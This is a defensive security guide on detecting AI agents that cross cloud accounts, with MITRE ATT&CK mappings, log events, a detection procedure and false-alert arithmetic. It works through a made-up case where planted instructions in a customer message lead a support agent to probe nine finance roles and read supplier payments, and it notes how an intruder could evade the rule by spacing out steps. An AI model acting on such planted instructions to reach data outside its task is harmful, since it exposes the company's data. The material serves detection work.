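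| Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism: Temporary Elevated Cloud Access | T1548.005 | Privilege Escalation | Borrows another identity's permissions for a short time |
| Remote Services: Cloud Services | T1021.007 | Lateral Movement | Logs in to the cloud with an account from the company's own network |
| Cloud Infrastructure Discovery | T1580 | Discovery | Lists machines, storage and databases |

The tactics come from version 19, except those for Trusted Relationship, which come from version 20. The Cloud Accounts description also mentions Defense Evasion, which MITRE has since split into two tactics.

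Only two of the six techniques belong to the Lateral Movement tactic, but the others can also be part of lateral movement. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) describes an intruder who breaks into an Azure machine that has a managed identity, Azure's counterpart to an execution role, and steals the identity's tokens to move across the cloud. Unit 42 did much the same with a Google service agent.

MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* also overlaps with *Temporary Elevated Cloud Access* (T1548.005), because it includes requests for short-lived tokens with another account's privileges on AWS and Google Cloud. To avoid labelling the same event in two ways, a security team can use T1548.005 for the request that obtains another identity's credentials and T1550.001 for the use of a stolen credential away from its owner.

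Of these techniques, Cloud Services fits agents least well. MITRE wrote it for employees whose company login also gives them access to the cloud, so it describes an agent that runs on an employee's login, which AWS says is common, but not an agent with its own execution role.

### Does the label matter to a responder?

Google files its cross-project findings for agents under discovery and privilege escalation. Its mapping of the finding for cross-project access tokens to T1134.001 also looks wrong, because MITRE describes that technique in terms of Windows processes and their tokens. Temporary Elevated Cloud Access would be a better match, since MITRE gives Google's Token Creator role as an example of it.

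AWS and MITRE also assign different tactics to the same technique. AWS's *Trusted Relationship* (2018), an entry in its catalogue of techniques, lists Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Persistence, whereas MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018) lists only Initial Access. Both choices are reasonable. If an intruder breaks into a supplier and uses its agent to enter the retailer's account, the retailer sees initial access, while an investigator who has followed the intruder from the supplier sees lateral movement.

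A responder investigating a single finding needs to know the agent, the source and target accounts, the time, and the data the agent reached. These facts are the same under any label, so the responder doesn't need to choose one.

The label matters more before the finding reaches the responder. A queue that shows only Lateral Movement findings hides Google's agent findings, and a rule that requires a Discovery alert followed by a Lateral Movement alert will never fire on them.

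ATT&CK labels can also change. When MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026, it reused the old tactic's number, TA0005, for one of the replacements, Stealth, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*. A search for TA0005 over two years of alerts can therefore return two different categories. Grouping alerts by agent and target account is safer, with the ATT&CK label kept as a description.

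### What to watch for each technique

The rules below assume that the team already knows which identities are agents and which account each belongs to.

| Technique | What an agent's use looks like | Log event to watch | Rule's condition | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Accounts | An agent uses its own permissions on something new in another account | Data-level calls in the target account | First use of this data store by this agent | Extra reads of a store the agent already uses |
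| Trusted Relationship | A supplier's agent enters a customer's account | AssumeRole from an outside account, or sign-in by a foreign blueprint principal | The outside account or credential is not on the approved list | An approved supplier whose credentials an intruder has stolen |
| Application Access Token | Someone uses a copy of the agent's credentials elsewhere | Calls with the agent's access key ID or token | The same credential appears from a network the agent doesn't use | An intruder working inside the agent's runtime |
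| Temporary Elevated Cloud Access | An agent obtains credentials for an identity in another account | AssumeRole on AWS, GenerateAccessToken or GenerateIdToken on Google Cloud | First time this agent obtains this identity | Identities the agent obtains every day |
| Cloud Services | An agent on an employee's login enters an account the employee doesn't use | User sign-in, or a role session in the employee's name | First entry by this user to this account | The log can't separate the agent from the employee |
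| Cloud Infrastructure Discovery | An agent lists the contents of another account | Calls that list buckets, machines or databases | Several kinds of listing within ten minutes | An agent that already knows what it wants |

For stolen or borrowed tokens on AWS, MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2025) lists three CloudTrail events to look for: AssumeRole, GetFederationToken and GetSessionToken. An agent with an execution role can call only AssumeRole, because AWS accepts the other two calls only from a user's long-lived credentials. If either of those two appears in an agent's activity, the agent is probably using somebody's personal keys. GetFederationToken deserves a quick response because MITRE warns that the session it creates may remain valid after an administrator deactivates the original credentials.

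The same analytic has a setting called RoleScope, which limits the role assumptions a team accepts for each type of account. For agents, the team can set it to a list of exact roles. The support agent's list would contain only OrderReader.

The rule for Temporary Elevated Cloud Access needs more adjustment. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Temporary Elevated Cloud Access Abuse (T1548.005)* (2025) links two CloudTrail events, PassRole and AssumeRole, if they occur within a chosen time of each other. But CloudTrail has no PassRole event, because PassRole is a permission rather than a call. To detect an intruder who creates a new agent with a powerful role attached, as BeyondTrust did on AgentCore, the team has to link the call that created the agent, which contains the role's name, to the first AssumeRole record for that role.

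For Trusted Relationship, MITRE describes a chain of behaviour in which an outside principal assumes a role, makes privileged calls in short succession, and connects from an unfamiliar network or place. Speed is poor evidence that an agent has been compromised, because an agent working normally also assumes a role and calls several services within seconds. The unfamiliar network is more useful, at least for detecting stolen credentials.

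On AWS, the discovery that matters for lateral movement often comes after the agent has moved into the other account, so a rule that requires discovery first would have the order wrong. MITRE's *Cloud Infrastructure Discovery* (2020) notes that the AWS call for listing storage buckets returns those owned by the caller's account. If the support agent makes this call under its execution role, it sees the support account's buckets but not the data account's, even if it can read a bucket there. To list the data account's buckets, it first has to assume a role in that account.

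### A procedure for any of the platforms

The individual rules work much better on records that someone has already sorted by agent. The following steps can run on AWS, Google Cloud or Entra:

1. **List the agent identities.** Include agents that share an account or use an employee's login, and mark them as such, because alerts about them will be less certain.
2. **Record each agent's owner and source account.** Add the date of deployment and, if the agent replaced an older one, the old identity. This prevents a redeployed agent from looking like a stranger.
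3. **Flag every request where the source and target accounts differ.** This produces an inventory of crossings, most of them legitimate.
4. **Join records wherever the identity changes.** Each later request should carry the name of the agent that started the session as well as the role or service account in the log.
5. **Compare each crossing with the declared trust relationships.** The team needs a list of which agent may enter which account, who approved it and why. A policy that admits a whole account doesn't count as approval for every agent in it.
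6. **Apply first-seen rules to the joined records.** Useful combinations are agent and target account, agent and borrowed identity, and agent and data store.
7. **Group the alerts by agent and raise the severity when they form a sequence.**

| Information needed | AWS | Google Cloud | Entra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identities | Execution roles, by name or attached runtime | Agent principals, plus accounts in effectiveIdentity | Agent identities and their blueprints |
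| Source account | Account number in the AssumeRole record | Project number in the agent's name | Tenant that owns the blueprint |
| Link across an identity change | sharedEventID, then access key ID | The token request, then the service account's calls | parentAppId from the agent to its blueprint |
| Declared trust | Role trust policies and resource policies | Roles granted on the project, folder and organisation | Blueprint principals and the permissions they hold |

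Step 4 has to come before step 6 because if the team applies first-seen rules to the names in the raw log, OrderReader's long history of reading orders will hide any new agent that starts using it.

When an agent impersonates a service account on Google Cloud, its token request is harder to link to its later calls than on AWS. The security team can see the request but may have to match the later calls to it by time and network address. MITRE's description of Temporary Elevated Cloud Access warns that an intruder is harder to detect when logs don't clearly show impersonation.

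Step 5 takes the most work because many companies will have no record of why they wrote certain policies. The retailer could start with agents that reach customer data or payments.

### Three weak signals in one sequence

Suppose the support team has grown tired of editing policies and has let its agent ask to assume any role in the company. The data and finance teams' trust policies still decide which of those requests succeed. One afternoon, a customer's message contains planted instructions to find out what the retailer pays its suppliers, and the agent follows them:

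```
14:02-14:05   Support log    AssumeRole refused for nine different
                             roles in the finance account

14:06         Both logs      AssumeRole allowed for PaymentReader
                             in the finance account

14:08         Finance log    PaymentReader reads the
                             supplier-payments table
```

None of these events would justify an urgent alert. Agents are refused whenever they lack a permission, and a model may try several alternatives on its own. PaymentReader trusts the whole support account, so AWS let the agent use it. The read looks normal because a weekly report in the support account uses PaymentReader to read the same table.

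The procedure changes how the last event looks. The access key ID connects the read to the session that began at 14:06, and the sharedEventID connects that session to agent-role-orders. The role has read this table many times, but the support agent never has. Step 5 also shows that nobody approved the support agent's entry to the finance account. A rule for the whole sequence could be:

```
Take the low-severity alerts for one agent over 24 hours

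Raise a high-severity alert if, in this order, the agent
    is refused by at least five different roles or resources
        in an account it has not entered before
    obtains credentials for an identity in that account
    reads a data store there that it has not read before
```

The finance team could not run this rule on its own log, because AWS records the refused role assumptions only in the support account.

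#### How much the sequence adds

An invented example gives an idea of the gain. Suppose the retailer has 200 agents, and its ordinary work produces 11 low-severity alerts a day:

```
Burst of refusals              4 a day    (1 agent in 50)
First entry to an account      2 a day    (1 agent in 100)
First read of a data store     5 a day    (1 agent in 40)

All three for the same agent on the same day, if unrelated:
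    1/50 x 1/100 x 1/40                = 1 in 200,000
    200 agents x 365 days / 200,000    = about 0.37 a year
```

Separately, the rules produce about 4,000 false alerts a year. If the three events were unrelated, the retailer would see them combined by chance about once every three years. If there were one attack a year and half of attacks produced all three events, about 58% of the high-severity alerts would be real.

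That is too optimistic, because the events are related. An agent usually enters a new account to read something, so a first read adds little evidence once the agent is inside. If every first entry led to a first read, the calculation would reduce to 1/50 × 1/100. That would give about 15 false alerts a year, still far fewer than 4,000, but only about 3% of the alerts would be real. A team can investigate one or two such alerts a month properly, by calling the agent's owner and reading the conversation that led to the requests.

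An intruder who knows the rule could evade it by waiting two days between steps. If the retailer extended the window to a week, the figure of 0.37 a year would rise to about 18, even if the events were unrelated.

An intruder who already knows PaymentReader's name causes no refusals, so the full sequence never appears. The retailer could raise a medium-severity alert when the last two events occur together, but in this example they do so about twice a day. It would first have to filter out most of those alerts by comparing them with declared trust relationships.

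#### What to feed into the rule

Vendors often assign these signals a very low severity. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud infrastructure enumeration activity* describes a rule with "Informational" severity that learns from 30 days of AWS or Google Cloud logs and examines ten minutes of activity at a time. A team that discards informational alerts before grouping them would lose the beginning of many sequences.

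The same rule has a deduplication period of five days. If that means it suppresses repeat alerts during that time, a harmless burst of listing on Monday could prevent an alert for a hostile one on Thursday. The sequence rule should therefore use the underlying events instead of the vendor's alerts.

Anthropic's research on attackers suggests that the number of ATT&CK techniques an agent seems to use would be a poor measure of severity. The company examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The stage of the attack at which they used AI was often more informative, with higher-risk attackers concentrating on the more demanding stages. This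 evidence is indirect because it compares people rather than alerts, but it supports giving more weight to a first read of payment data than to a fourth kind of listing.

### A new agent that sets off the same alerts

The next morning, the support team deploys an agent that handles returns. It needs a role named ReturnsReader in the data account, but the data team has forgotten to add the new agent to the role's trust policy:

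```
09:58         Support log    Deployment system creates
                             agent-role-returns

10:04-10:09   Support log    AssumeRole refused six times,
                             always for ReturnsReader

10:21         Data log       An engineer on the data team edits
                             ReturnsReader's trust policy

10:24         Both logs      AssumeRole allowed for ReturnsReader

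10:25         Data log       ReturnsReader reads the returns table
```

Within half an hour, the agent is repeatedly refused, obtains an identity in another account and reads a table for the first time. A rule that only counted refusals would give this the same high severity as the payments attack.

The procedure gives a different result. The inventory from steps 1 and 2 contains the new role, its owner and its deployment that morning. Steps 3 and 4 flag the crossing and link the read to the returns agent. Step 5 confirms that the data team approved this agent for this account. Step 6 still raises two low-severity alerts, for the first entry and the first read. But the sequence rule doesn't fire, because it requires five different roles or resources and all six refusals involve one role.

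| | Support agent | Returns agent |
|---|---|---|
| Roles that refused the agent | Nine | One, six times |
| Policy change before the successful attempt | None | The data team edited the trust policy |
| Approved to enter the target account | No | Yes |
| Age of the agent's role | Months | Minutes |

A policy change between the failures and the success is probably the best clue that the agent was running a legitimate deployment and not guessing its way in. When a deployment fails because of a missing permission, somebody usually has to fix the permission before the agent succeeds. An intruder can succeed without any policy change if one of the guesses happens to be right.

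The age of a role is a less useful signal for agents than for employees. MITRE's analytic for Cloud Infrastructure Discovery treats listing calls from new identities as a sign of risk, which makes sense for employees because companies hire at a modest rate. But teams can deploy agents several times a week, so a detector that gave much weight to newness would mainly flag new releases.

The retailer still shouldn't silence alerts for new agents altogether. An intruder could add a malicious agent to a release, and an intruder with permission to edit trust policies could make the same reassuring policy change. The two low-severity alerts can go to the agent's owner, who should be able to confirm the deployment in a minute. If the owner doesn't recognize the returns agent, the alerts become urgent.

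Sloppy deployments can still set off the high-severity rule. If a developer gives the returns agent permission to look for any suitable role and lets the model try ten of them, the agent's behaviour closely resembles an attack. The team would have to investigate, and would have good reason to ask the developer to narrow the permission.

### Why a denial is easier to judge

In the payments attack, the support agent could read the payments table because it was allowed to request any role. If the support team limits that permission to OrderReader and another message carries the same planted instructions, AWS will refuse all ten requests, including the one for PaymentReader, and the agent won't read the table.

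The limit also makes the attempt easier to detect. When AWS allowed the request for PaymentReader, an analyst had to work out whether the support agent had a legitimate reason to be in the finance account. Once AWS refuses it, the analyst can instead ask why an agent with one approved role tried ten others, and there are far fewer innocent explanations for that.

The same reasoning can help with planted text that makes an agent misuse data it is allowed to read. Suppose the support agent reads 5,000 orders a day and a hostile message makes it read 40 more that belong to other customers. If the agent can read the whole table, those 40 reads are less than 1% of its traffic and look like the rest. If each session's credentials cover only the current customer's orders, AWS refuses all 40. If data-level logging is on, the data team would see 40 refusals for an agent that might normally have two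 or three a week.

This works only if the customer's identity comes from a signed login token, not from the model. The AWS arrangement that limits each session to certain rows uses such a token.

MITRE recommends data perimeters and token binding against stolen credentials. A request refused by either control is strong evidence of theft, because a working agent has little reason to send its credentials from the wrong network or without its certificate. The likely innocent causes are changes to the agent's network and mistakes in the policy, and the team can check both.

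Preventive limits are weaker against discovery. MITRE's *Cloud Service Discovery*, which covers a related technique, says preventive controls can't easily stop that technique because it abuses ordinary system features. An agent that manages storage has to list buckets, so a hostile request for the list succeeds and looks routine. The retailer can still block listing calls from agents that never need them, such as one that answers delivery questions.

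An access policy that is too strict makes detection worse. If the returns agent's policy leaves out a table the agent needs every day, the agent will be denied access every day, and the team will learn to ignore the denials. Denials are useful only while they are rare, so the agent's owner has to correct the policy when legitimate work keeps failing.

The team also has to collect the refusals, which some ready-made rules and default log settings leave out.

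### How well do such rules work?

It is unclear how well rules like these would detect a misused agent. MITRE lists 1,770 analytics for company systems in version 20, but those for the techniques here don't include detection rates or false alert counts. They list the events to look for and the settings each company has to choose values for, such as the acceptable distance between where someone obtained a token and where they used it.

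The academic studies of CloudTrail logs are of limited help. The synthetic records used to test the zero trust framework contain too many attacks to predict how often a real company would get false alerts. The graph neural network study is evidence that step 4 is feasible on CloudTrail data, but not that the sequence rule would recognise a hostile agent.

Anthropic's study covers real attackers, but it doesn't test detectors. Anthropic's *attack navigator* explains that the company chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to map their techniques, so they may not be typical of all the accounts it banned. IT-Online reports that 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used AI to help with lateral movement, but the study doesn't show how many of their victims noticed. Its attackers also use AI as a tool, whereas the support agent belongs to the victim and has legitimate access.

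The retailer can test its own rules on a small scale by staging the payments attack 20 times in test accounts, with different timing and roles, and including runs in which the intruder already knows the role's name. If the rules detected 18 of the 20, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99% (the 95% confidence interval). That range is too wide to compare two good rules, though 20 runs are enough to reveal a broken one.

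The team can estimate how often the rules raise false alerts by running them over past logs. Thirty days without a false alert would be encouraging, but the true rate could still be one every ten days, or about 36 a year. The month should include several new deployments, because they produce the harmless activity that most resembles an attack.
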